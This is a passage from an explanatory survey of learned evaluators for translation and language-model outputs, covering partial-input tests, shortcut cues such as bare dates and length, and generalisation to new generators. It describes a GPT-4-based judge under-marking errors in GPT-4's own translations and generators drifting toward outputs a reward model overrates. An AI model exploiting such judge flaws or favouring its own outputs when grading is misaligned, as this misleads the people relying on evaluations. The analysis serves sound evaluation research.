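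TransQuest also failed to penalise copied sources, but probably for a different reason. Kanojia and colleagues suggest that its multilingual encoder treats two identical sentences as equivalent, whatever their language. If so, TransQuest did compare the source and output, but treated them as a perfect match without testing whether the output was in English. OpenKiwi detected copied sources in Sinhala and Nepali because it has a separate vocabulary for the output language, in which the copied words were unknown.

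For most language pairs, the judges that separated the two types of edit more clearly also correlated better with human scores. An ordinary correlation with human scores therefore partly reflects sensitivity to meaning, but it can hide a complete failure on a rare error such as a missing "not".

### What a partial-input test can prove

A high partial-input score shows that one text, either the source or the output, contains enough cues to predict many of the labels, but not that the full judge relies on those cues. In the 2019 English–German results, the source alone gave 94.6% of the full correlation and the output alone gave 90.5%. If a high score from one text proved that the full judge ignored the other, these two results would imply that it ignored both texts.

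Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) examined this gap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Datasets for this task are known for hypotheses that give away the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premises of 600 examples and found that a model trained on such data could still learn to take the premise into account.

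A low partial-input score can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by adding code words to a natural language inference dataset, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neutral | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | follows | neutral |
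| E | neutral | contradicts | follows |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model given one code word and no other input can do no better than chance. A model given both code words can get every answer right by memorising nine combinations, without understanding the sentences.

The problem also occurs in real data. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time on SNLI, a standard inference dataset. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had missed. The added noun was usually a word like "camera" or "train", which gives a human reader almost no information about the answer.

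A translation judge could use a similar shortcut by giving a low score whenever the lengths of source and output differ too much. This shortcut requires both texts, so a partial-input test, which gives the judge only one of them, would miss it even though the judge ignores what the texts mean. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a judge checks meaning.

### Tests on newer judges

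Researchers can test whether a judge uses a cue by moving the cue and leaving everything that matters in place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) did this with judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and identify the step that went wrong. In one set of 311 runs of a text-game agent, the benchmark's creators had inserted an error into each run, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Picking the last step with any written reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

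Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% or more. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1 lost about 4 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 5, also without fine-tuning, lost 9. The fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and those with 8 billion lost 31 and 36. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points from the same change, so nearly all of its later dependence on where the reasoning stopped came from training on the labels.

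Seeing the source can help language-model judges a great deal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that showing a judge the source raised recall, the share of faulty outputs the judge caught, by 0.322. On news summaries, a judge without the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where guessing would give 0.5. Translation results are less consistent. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which adding the source sometimes made language models worse at scoring translations.

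In *Best-of-N* tests, a reward model picks one of several candidate solutions. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, in such tests on mathematics problems, removing the question made little difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions, while shuffling the questions reduced it the most. In one set of tests, average accuracy with shuffled questions fell to 24.0%, below the baseline of 24.8%. The reward models could evidently score a solution without its question, but a mismatched question still affected their choices, which a test that only removed the question would have missed.

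Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, replaced the prompts given to reward models and language-model judges with one fixed instruction. The correlation between the average score for the responses to a prompt and the average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that part of the drop may have occurred because the judges were not used to such an input. The experiment also doesn't show whether the judges had checked each response against its original prompt or had learned which prompts usually get good answers, much as a source-only judge learns which sentences are easy to translate.

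## Easy outputs that score near perfect for any source

Partial-input tests show how well a judge could do without comparing source and output, but not which outputs it gets wrong. Bare dates are one example. Kocyigit and colleagues found that "December 14, 1964" could score close to 1 with many unrelated sentences. The same thing happened on a larger scale in BUCC, a contest dataset whose organisers hid translated news sentences among Wikipedia text for participants to find. Strings like "June 10 1981" and "10. Juni 1981" were sometimes the highest-scoring candidates for thousands of its sentences.

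Kocyigit's group blames the training data, which have no sources paired with unrelated translations and no low scores for outputs the engine always gets right. Dates are one example, since translating them takes little more than a dictionary lookup. Scores vary more in the Nepali and Sinhala data, but the group doesn't think this prevents the problem, because the variation comes from weaker engines.

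The group did not count how many outputs behaved like this or how often the engines mistranslated a date. Bare dates may not have been in the training data, because Fomicheva and colleagues looked for source sentences of 50 to 150 characters when they built MLQE, and "December 14, 1964" has only 17. The judge was probably trained on dates only inside longer sentences. If so, its score for a bare date would be an extrapolation, either from those dates or from short and simple text in general.

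### Translation search as a stress test

To see how judges handle unrelated pairs, Kocyigit's group gave them a task called parallel corpus mining, which means finding the sentences in two collections that translate each other. On Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short everyday sentences, the test works as follows:

1. Take N source sentences and their N translations.
2. Have the judge score every source with every translation, which gives N × N scores.
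3. For each source, pick the translation with the highest score.
4. Count the share of sources for which the pick is correct.

With 1,000 sentences, the judge produces a million scores. An ordinary quality estimation test would use only the 1,000 that belong to matching pairs.

An invented example shows what a single date can do to the result. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Source | June 10, 1981 | The shop is closed. | She sold the horse. | It rained all week. |
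|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Juni 1981 | **0.98** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Der Laden ist geschlossen. | **0.97** | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Sie hat das Pferd verkauft. | **0.97** | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Es hat die ganze Woche geregnet. | **0.96** | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Thirteen of the 16 scores are sensible. The matching pairs, on the diagonal, all score well, and unrelated pairs score badly except in the date's column. But the date has the highest score in every row, so the judge picks the correct translation for only one sentence in four. With N sentences, one such column makes N − 1 scores wrong and cuts the accuracy to 1/N. For 1,000 sentences, fewer than 0.1% of the scores are wrong, but the accuracy is 0.1%.

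A judge can therefore have low accuracy in this test because it is wrong about nearly everything or because it overrates a few outputs. One way to tell which is to subtract each candidate's average score over all the sources from its individual scores. The date's average is 0.97, so its adjusted scores are all close to zero, and each of the four sources then gets its correct translation. If this correction restored most of a real judge's accuracy, constant high scores would be the main problem. Kocyigit's group don't report trying it. People who mine translations by comparing sentence vectors use a similar correction, called margin scoring. They use it because raw similarities are poorly calibrated from one sentence to the next, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain.

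Searching in both directions can also remove wrong matches. BUCC is too large to score every pair, so Kocyigit's group made a shortlist with a model that needs less compute, then kept a pair only if each sentence was the other's best match. In the example, this rule would stop the date from being matched with three wrong sources, but it would not recover their translations, because the date would still score highest for those sources.

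### How the judges did before any negative examples

The group tested TransQuest, the winner of WMT's 2020 quality estimation contest, and their own judge with the two added English tasks. The table gives each judge's correlation with human scores on MLQE and the share of Tatoeba translations it found. The last column shows the result for LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model trained on at least 20 million translated pairs.

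| Language pair | TransQuest: correlation | TransQuest: found | With English tasks: correlation | With English tasks: found | LaBSE: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.408 | 7% | 0.418 | 3% | 97% |
| English–Chinese | 0.471 | 5% | 0.512 | 64% | 95% |
| Nepali–English | 0.769 | 12% | 0.777 | 53% | 85% |
| Sinhala–English | 0.634 | 20% | 0.675 | 46% | 92% |

TransQuest's results are poor, but they are well above chance. A pure Judge B, the invented judge that ignores the source, would pick the same translation every time and be right once in 1,000 on the German and Chinese tests, and slightly more often on the smaller Nepali and Sinhala sets. TransQuest found about 70 of the 1,000 German translations, so it picked at least that many different candidates, and the source must have affected its scores.

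The English tasks raised accuracy by 59 points for Chinese and 26 for Sinhala, even though they raised correlation by 0.041 for both. Adding unrelated pairs to the training data later raised all four accuracies to between 74% and 97%.

The Tatoeba results also don't show that dates caused the failures, because the group doesn't report which candidates won. Most Tatoeba sentences are short and easy to translate, so many candidates may have scored near the top of the scale, with tiny differences in score determining which one was chosen.

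### Other possible causes

The explanation that the engine never gets dates wrong fits what the group saw. But dates are also very short and mostly digits, and the judge that scored them had learned from mostly high labels.

The high labels are the easiest of these explanations to assess. In MLQE's English–German data, the median human score was 88.7 out of 100, and three-quarters of translations scored above 80.7. An uncertain judge predicts a score near the average, which is high here, so the labels could explain why an unfamiliar string scores well. They don't explain why a date outscores thousands of ordinary sentences, which should benefit just as much from the high average. The retrieval results follow the labels only loosely. TransQuest did better on Nepali and Sinhala, where the median scores were 33.7 and 51.3, than on German and Chinese. But within each pair it did better on the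 language with the higher median, as it did better on Sinhala than on Nepali, and better on German than on Chinese, whose median was 70.7.

More specifically, a judge might give a translation a high score because it shares numbers with the source. "10. Juni 1981" and "June 10 1981", for example, have most of their characters in common. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, found such a preference in pretrained encoders. They ranked web-crawled sentence pairs in English, Sinhala and Tamil by the similarity of each encoder's vectors for the two sentences. XLM-R's top pairs were mostly short, with overlapping numbers, acronyms or web addresses. LaBSE also ranked pairs with shared numbers and dates highly, while the top pairs from a third encoder, LASER3, were mostly ordinary text. One of the short pairs they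 list is "July 21:" and its Tamil translation.

TransQuest is built on XLM-R, so the high scores it gives dates could come partly from the encoder rather than from the translation engine's errors. But digit overlap can raise the score only when the source also contains digits. Overlap might explain the scores of some Wikipedia sentences in BUCC, many of which mention years, but not why a date scores well with any source.

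### Length bias

Length is the best-studied of these alternatives. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors, and lengthened them one segment at a time. Each segment was one or two sentences from the same document, so the text still read naturally. Although the quality stayed the same, all six judges scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for Google's MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. The drop was largest, at 5.4 to 13.5 points, for the language model Qwen3-8B, which was prompted with only a few examples of how to mark errors.

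A minor error lowers a score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 in effect penalized the extra text for one or two minor errors that weren't there. Some drop is reasonable for a judge that adds up error penalties and allows for some chance of error in any passage, because longer text has more places for an error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large for this to explain.

They found a likely cause in MetricX-24's training data, where the share of perfect scores falls as the text gets longer, so the judge marks long text down even when it is right. Larger versions of the model, trained on the same data, did not reliably reduce the bias. The proposed explanation for dates is very similar. Dates never appear in the training data with a low score, so the judge marks them up even when they are wrong.

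To test the cause, Zhang's team retrained the judge to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied its prediction by the length to get a total. This reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments and changed the judge's results on standard tests by at most 1.5 points. The result is strong evidence that how the labels vary with length matters. Adding long, error-free passages to the training data would have been a more direct test, because the retraining changed what the judge had to predict but not the mix of examples.

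The passages in this experiment were far longer than a date, so they don't show how large the bias would be for dates. A preference for short text also depends on how researchers measure it. Zhang's team compared longer and shorter translations of the same source, using 1,759 pairs that two human annotators had each rated as equal in quality. An unbiased judge would favor the shorter translation 50% of the time. Averaged over ten languages, MetricX-24 favored it 56.4% of the time when translating out of English and 51.9% into English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored it 40.6% and 42.2% of the time.

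### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could answer part of this question without any new training. They could collect outputs of about 15 characters and sort them by whether they contain digits and whether the engine usually translates them correctly. The hard cases could be short idioms and unusual names. Researchers would then score each output against unrelated sources, some with digits and some without. If the scores depend on how reliably the engine translates an output, easy outputs should score higher than hard ones of the same length and with the same kind of characters. If shortness is the cause, all of them should score about equally well.

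A stronger test would be to make an engine mistranslate some dates, have annotators score the results, and swap them into the training data for other bad translations with similar lengths and scores. This would change only how dates are scored in the data, leaving the overall spread of lengths and scores the same. Researchers would need to train several judges with different random seeds, because judges trained on identical data can behave differently. If Kocyigit and colleagues are right, dates should no longer score high with unrelated sources, while other easy outputs, such as prices, largely should. If dates kept their high scores, length or the encoder would be a better explanation.

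### Mismatched and formulaic text in recent work

Judges trained on scored translations can still misscore unrelated sentences. Siani, Kernerman and Kernerman (2026), in *Semi-Synthetic Parallel Data for Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a BERT judge on about 200,000 English–Hebrew pairs and got a correlation of 0.85 on their test set. But the judge gave randomly chosen Hebrew sentences a range of scores, not consistently the lowest. They report this from manual checks, without figures.

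Siani and colleagues' data included output from three translation engines as well as professional translations, so variety alone did not prevent the failure. Every output was still an attempt to translate its own source. Many of the low scores came from errors of gender and number that they had inserted into the Hebrew. A judge can often detect such errors, like a plural verb with a singular subject, from the Hebrew alone.

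Text crawled from the web contains unrelated pairs because the software that matches sentences from different pages makes mistakes. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, tested how well a judge removes them. Their judge, BLEURT-QE, was trained on six years of human scores from WMT, covering many engines and language pairs. They compared it with Bicleaner, a tool trained to decide whether one sentence translates another. For each kind of noise, they mixed 200,000 bad English–German pairs with the same number of originals and kept the higher-scoring half. A perfect filter would keep none of the bad pairs, and random choice would keep 50% of them.

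| Kind of noise | Kept by BLEURT-QE | Kept by Bicleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled translations | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Text in the wrong languages | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| English side copied from the German, or the reverse | 47.6–63.8% | 0.0% |
| One side cut short | 13.4–35.2% | 7.5–13.9% |

BLEURT-QE did much better on shuffled pairs than TransQuest's retrieval results would suggest, but the two tests are hard to compare. In the shuffled-pair test, an unrelated pair only has to score below the middle of the whole collection, while in retrieval the right translation has to beat every other candidate. An overrated date would be one error among 200,000 shuffled pairs, but it could ruin a whole retrieval test. The 8.1% still amounts to about 16,000 unrelated pairs, and Peter and colleagues don't say what those pairs had in common. They left short segments out of the experiment because it wasn't clear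 what a filter should do with them.

BLEURT-QE could also detect small mismatches in formulaic text. Crawled data contain many sentences built from one template, such as "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm", and the matching software sometimes pairs two with different details. In one case, the German sentence had Friedrichshafen instead of Stockholm, and BLEURT-QE rejected the pair while Bicleaner kept it. Filtering the English–German data with BLEURT-QE raised the average length from 14.4 to 15.5 words, so it was not simply favoring short text. A judge trained on many engines can therefore compare names and numbers in the two texts, at least in some cases, so TransQuest's behavior with dates may not hold for every judge.

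*A Framework for Large-Scale Parallel Corpus Evaluation* (Chaplynskyi and Zakharov, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison on crawled text. Six judges, including versions of CometKiwi and MetricX, scored 55 million English–Ukrainian pairs, and language students scored a sample of 9,775. The judges generally gave higher scores than the students. The best formula for combining the six judges accounted for 59.2% of the variation in the students' scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to explain each score before giving it, reached 0.76 by itself. The students often disagreed with each other, which limits how high these figures could go.

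The sample covers a wide range of lengths, but Chaplynskyi and Zakharov don't report separate results for short or unrelated pairs. Because they released the students' scores, other researchers could check whether the judges overrate short pairs in particular.

A high score for good translations is no evidence that a judge will reject bad ones. Ibrahim and colleagues compared nine judges on 83 million pairs, all professional translations, so a judge that gave every pair a 1 would have come first. They acknowledge this limit. To check separately whether a pair is a translation at all, they compare sentence vectors. The best encoder they tested averaged a mean reciprocal rank of 0.963 over 6,654 translation directions, where 1 means the correct translation always comes first and 0.5 means it always comes second.

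Sentence vectors seem to help most when some pairs are not translations at all. On the Ukrainian data, the similarity of LaBSE's vectors correlated at 0.59 with the students' scores. Zaikis and colleagues used a different encoder on Welocalize's production translations, where every output was an attempt to translate its source. Acceptable segments had an average similarity of 0.951, and unacceptable ones 0.947.

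Such a check can still let short, formulaic pairs through, since XLM-R and LaBSE ranked pairs like these highest in the Sinhala and Tamil data. Fernando and colleagues trained translation engines on the 100,000 top-ranked pairs, then on the top 100,000 that remained after they removed sentences of fewer than five words. Removing the short sentences raised scores by up to 15.27 points with XLM-R's ranking and 12.08 with LaBSE's on chrF++, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale. Part of the gain may have come from the extra text, since 100,000 longer pairs contain more words than 100,000 short ones.

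## What happens when the generator changes

How easy an output is depends on the generator. When a company replaces its translation engine, or a laboratory releases a new language model, some old mistakes disappear and new ones appear. A judge already in use has learned only from the old mistakes. The generalisation gap between generators is the accuracy the judge loses on the new outputs.

The gap is hard to measure because a better generator's remaining errors may be harder for any judge to spot, and its outputs usually vary less in quality, which lowers correlations even if the judge is as accurate as before.

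### Training on weak generators, testing on strong ones

Singh and colleagues studied this problem in language-model judges. They sorted open-weight models by how often a single attempt solved a problem from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Models in the weak group, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while those in the strong group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. The strong models are generally newer, so the weak group represents the generators a judge learned from and the strong group represents the ones it later has to grade.

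Both responses in a pair came from the same generator, so a judge could not pick the winner by recognising the better model's style. The weak and strong sets also covered the same questions. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B as judges, and never trained a judge on responses from its own base model.

They compared three training methods: imitating correct judgements (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), favouring correct judgements over incorrect ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and combining the two.

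A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct response in both orders of presentation. Flipping a coin would therefore give 25%, and always picking the first response would give 0%. These are the accuracies on questions that the judges had not seen in training:

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
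|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
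| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Write A(weak, strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones, and so on. Singh and colleagues define two main measures:

FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong).

All nine judges trained on older generators' responses lost accuracy when they graded newer generators, by 0.9 to 6.2 points (a change called FutureProof). Training the judges on the newer generators' responses instead improved their accuracy on those generators by 0.3 to 7.6 points (RefreshAdvantage). The gains were smallest for the judges trained with SFT alone.

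### Harder errors or unfamiliar ones

A negative FutureProof has two possible causes. The judge may have fitted itself to the weak generators' errors, or the strong generators' errors may be harder for any judge. Models without any judge training help to separate the two, because they cannot have fitted themselves to either group. They also did worse on strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points:

| Average accuracy | Weak responses | Strong responses |
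|---|---|---|
| No judge training (three models) | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak responses (nine judges) | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong responses (nine judges) | 53.4% | 55.0% |

The untrained models lost 3.5 points on average, and the judges trained on weak responses lost 3.6. FutureProof alone therefore provides no evidence that training had fitted the judges to old errors.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because both judges take the same test. If strong responses are harder, they are harder for both, and the difficulty cancels out. But strong responses might also be better training material in general, perhaps because their reasoning is cleaner, and that would raise RefreshAdvantage too. A third measure helps here:

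BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak).

The judge trained on strong responses did 1.1 points worse on average at grading weak responses than the judge trained on weak ones, so strong responses are not simply better training material.

A simple additive model puts rough sizes on the three effects. Let d be the extra difficulty of strong responses, t the general benefit of training on them, and h the benefit of being tested on the group used in training. Then

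FutureProof = −d − h

RefreshAdvantage = t + h

BackCompatibility = t − h.

The averages are −3.6, 4.1 and −1.1, which give h = 2.6, t = 1.5 and d = 1.0. By this estimate, fitting to the older generators explains most of the drop. The split is only approximate because the model assumes that h is the same for both groups and the accuracies have no error bars.

The value of d is well below the 3.5 points that the untrained models lost. Strong generators' errors may be hard to recognise at first but much easier after training on examples. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones.

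The effects were smaller on a second dataset, MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, and relies more on knowledge than on long reasoning. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for h, 1.7 for t and almost nothing for d. Most of the gain from retraining on MMLU-Pro therefore seems to come from strong responses being better training material, which would help a judge whichever generator it graded.

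The strong-trained judges were also tested on responses from the same strong generators that produced their training responses, an advantage that a real replacement judge might lack. The study doesn't show how well they would grade responses from a strong generator that was not used in their training.

### Updating an old judge and grading new questions

A small loss on old generators may be acceptable in an evaluation pipeline if the judge can grade new ones. With DPO or the combined recipe, the judges trained on strong responses lost at most 2.9 points on weak responses, and three of the six matched or beat the judges trained on weak responses.

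Singh and colleagues also tried an approach that takes less compute, which was to train the DPO judge further on strong responses after training it on weak ones. They say this continual training removes most of the benefit of starting again for the two Mistral models, but their raw accuracies don't support this. On strong responses, continual training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama, 0 for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral 24B, while training from scratch on strong responses raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The updated judges had only one pass through the new data, compared with three for the judges trained from scratch, so a longer update might have done better.

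New questions caused larger losses than new generators. With the same generators but new questions, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy on DeepScaleR fell by an average of 4.9 points. Mistral 24B, trained on strong responses with both methods, fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. The untrained models lost at most 1.7 points between the same two sets of questions, so the new questions were barely harder. One explanation is that the judges had partly memorised the answers to the training questions, each of which came with a correct response. This would have let them grade responses to those questions well without checking the reasoning.

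### Unseen generators in other tasks

The problem is older than language-model judges. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017), in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, built a judge for programs that turn structured data, such as a restaurant's name, area and price range, into sentences. Crowd workers rated outputs from three such programs on a scale from 1 to 6.

The team then treated one program as new and compared three ways of training the judge to grade it. When the judge was trained only on about 1,280 ratings of the other two programs, its correlation with human ratings was 0.097. When it was given only 200 ratings of the new program's outputs, half of them set aside for validation, the correlation was 0.341. Combining the two sets gave 0.174, so adding the other programs' ratings made the judge worse.

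All three judges were evaluated on the same test, so neither harder errors nor a narrower range of quality can explain the differences between them. But each judge was a small recurrent network that learned its word vectors from scratch, and a pretrained model might carry over better to a new program. Adding artificially damaged sentences to the training data also narrowed the gap, to 0.247 without the new program's ratings and 0.390 with only those ratings.

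*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. The largest drop across its five experimental settings was 7%, which appears to be the implicit model's shortfall against the explicit one. Three of the settings changed the questions and the responses together, and a fourth changed only the questions. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), overstates this result, citing it as evidence that reward models' accuracy can drop by up to 7% on responses from a different model.

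In the fifth setting, Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the generator by keeping the questions from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and generating new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 labelled the better response. The implicit reward model again did worse than the explicit one, though the paper shows this result only in a chart.

The drops were much larger when the whole dataset changed. An explicit reward model based on Gemma 2B scored 77.5% on held-out UltraFeedback data and averaged 65.6% on five other datasets. But the datasets differed in their labellers as well as their generators. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people, whose preferences may have differed from GPT-4's, labelled most of the others.

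Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. The drop shows that the model is sensitive to unfamiliar text, but a new generator doesn't put random words in its responses.

### Why better outputs lower the correlation

Translation researchers usually report correlations, and these can fall when the generator improves even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error that is independent of it. Write σ for the standard deviation of the human scores and ε for that of the errors. The correlation is then

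r = σ ÷ √(σ² + ε²).

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and human scores have a standard deviation of 20, the judge's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.89. If the human scores for a better engine's output have a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

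It matters for a result in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025), which tested CometKiwi on the English–German systems with the best and worst average human scores in WMT's 2022 translation contest. CometKiwi's correlation with the human scores was 0.453 on the worst system and 0.202 on the best. The gap could mean that CometKiwi had learned the errors of weaker engines, but by the formula above, the same judge would produce both figures if the best system's scores varied about 41% as much as the worst system's.

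Dinh and Niehues also tested scores that involve no training on human ratings. They ran each translation through a separate translation model and measured the probability the model assigned to it. Their own version of this score, which gives full credit to a word when several good alternatives share the probability, had a correlation that fell from 0.338 on the worst system to 0.178 on the best. The correlations for three other scores of this general kind fell by 39% to 48%, compared with 55% for CometKiwi. These three don't include plain sequence probability, which hardly worked on either system.

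Scores that involved no quality training fell nearly as much as CometKiwi's, so most of CometKiwi's drop probably has little to do with the errors it was trained on. The remaining difference might arise because CometKiwi fits the best system poorly, but one pair of systems isn't enough to tell. Reporting the standard deviation of each system's human scores would show how much of the drop is due to range restriction.

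The same pattern appears within a single contest. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) compared different systems' translations of the same English–German sources. CometKiwi's rank correlation with human scores was 0.411 for all translations and 0.182 for those without a major error. The correlation for BLEU, which involves no training, fell from 0.303 to 0.146. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of scores and the many ties among good translations may be responsible.

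Researchers did find one judge with a bias towards a particular generator. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark translation errors, often marked none in GPT-4's own translations, even where people had marked some. Range restriction can't explain this bias, because the judge's scores were too high for one system in particular.

Range restriction also affects rankings of whole systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined WMT results in which automatic metrics correlated with human rankings at up to 0.9. A few systems with unusually good or bad scores could change these correlations drastically, and the metrics were much less reliable at telling similar systems apart.

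A low correlation is a problem even when the translations span a narrow range of quality, because someone choosing between two good translations needs a judge that can separate them. But retraining on the new engine's outputs will help only if the judge systematically misjudges that engine's errors. If the judge is as accurate as before and the differences in quality are now smaller than its random error, it needs to become more precise.

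### Checks that carry over to another generator

Some learned checks still work when the generator changes. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) used a language model to write sets of Python functions that test whether an output is correct. They gave the model GPT-4.1's outputs, labeled right or wrong, and it revised the functions over 20 rounds based on the cases they misjudged. Each final set had one to six functions. The researchers then applied these functions, unchanged, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

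They repeated this with five language models as the writers of the functions and measured performance with F1, a score that combines how many of the accepted outputs are correct with how many of the correct ones get accepted. The averages over the five writers are:

| Task | F1 on GPT-4.1's outputs | F1 on Gemini's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.6 | 58.3 |
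| IFBench (following instructions) | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 76.6 | 55.0 |

On three of the four tasks, the checks did about as well on the new generator as on the old one. Small changes in F1 mean little, because F1 also depends on how many outputs are correct, which differs between generators. But on ComplexFuncBench, the F1 of GPT-5.4's revised functions fell from 85.1 to 49.7, which is too large a drop to dismiss. Four of the five unrevised function sets also scored exactly 49.7 on the same outputs, which suggests that they all returned the same verdict for every output. If so, GPT-5.4's revised functions had become useless on Gemini's outputs.

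A handful of readable functions has less capacity to fit one generator's habits than a neural network with billions of weights. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that revision shifted the functions from checking whether certain items appeared towards checking whether the answer was consistent. But format checks remained the most common type, and those can easily fail when a new generator lays out its answers differently. The approach also suits tasks where code can test part of the answer, and there are fewer such tests for translation.

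### When the judge changes the generator

The judge can also cause the generator to change. When people use a judge to select outputs or train a generator, they move the generator towards whatever the judge overrates.

Selection alone can make a rare error more common. Suppose a generator makes an unusual error in one output per thousand, and the judge scores that error above every normal output. A system that samples 20 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one will return the error whenever it appears among the 20. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so the error becomes roughly 20 times as common. It may have been too rare to appear in the judge's training data.

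Training the generator on the judge's scores can have a stronger effect. In the usual setup, which Lin and colleagues describe, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If G is the original generator, the best possible solution gives each output a probability proportional to

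G(y | x) × exp(f(x, y) ÷ β).

Suppose a bad output starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and the judge scores it 1.0 and every other output 0.5. With β at 0.1, its probability rises to about 1.5%. With β at 0.05, it rises to 69%. Real training usually stops short of this solution, but the calculation shows how a rare output that the judge overrates can become most of what the generator produces.

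Translation developers already use QE scores as training rewards; Agrawal and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2024), among others. If a judge gives a bare date a high score whatever the source text, the worst case would be a generator that learned to translate everything as a date. The penalty makes this unlikely as long as the original generator almost never does it.

Lin and colleagues ran a small version of this process with language models. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, then used them without retraining them to improve a generator, Gemma 2B, over two rounds. In each round, the current version of the generator wrote eight responses per prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the generator was trained to prefer the best.

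Before these rounds, the generator's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. With the explicit reward model, it rose to 13.6% after the first round and 13.9% after the second. With the implicit one, it rose to 11.0% and then 11.1%. The reward model that performed better on unfamiliar responses also produced the better generator. With both reward models, the win rate barely rose in the second round. An outdated reward model could explain this, but so could the limits of a small generator.

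Using the same judge to shape a generator and then to evaluate it creates another problem, which Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They studied two ways it arises in translation. In the first, a judge selects the training data. The team fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2B, each on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three reference-free judges. For English–Chinese, each judge gave its highest score to the model trained on the data that judge had selected.

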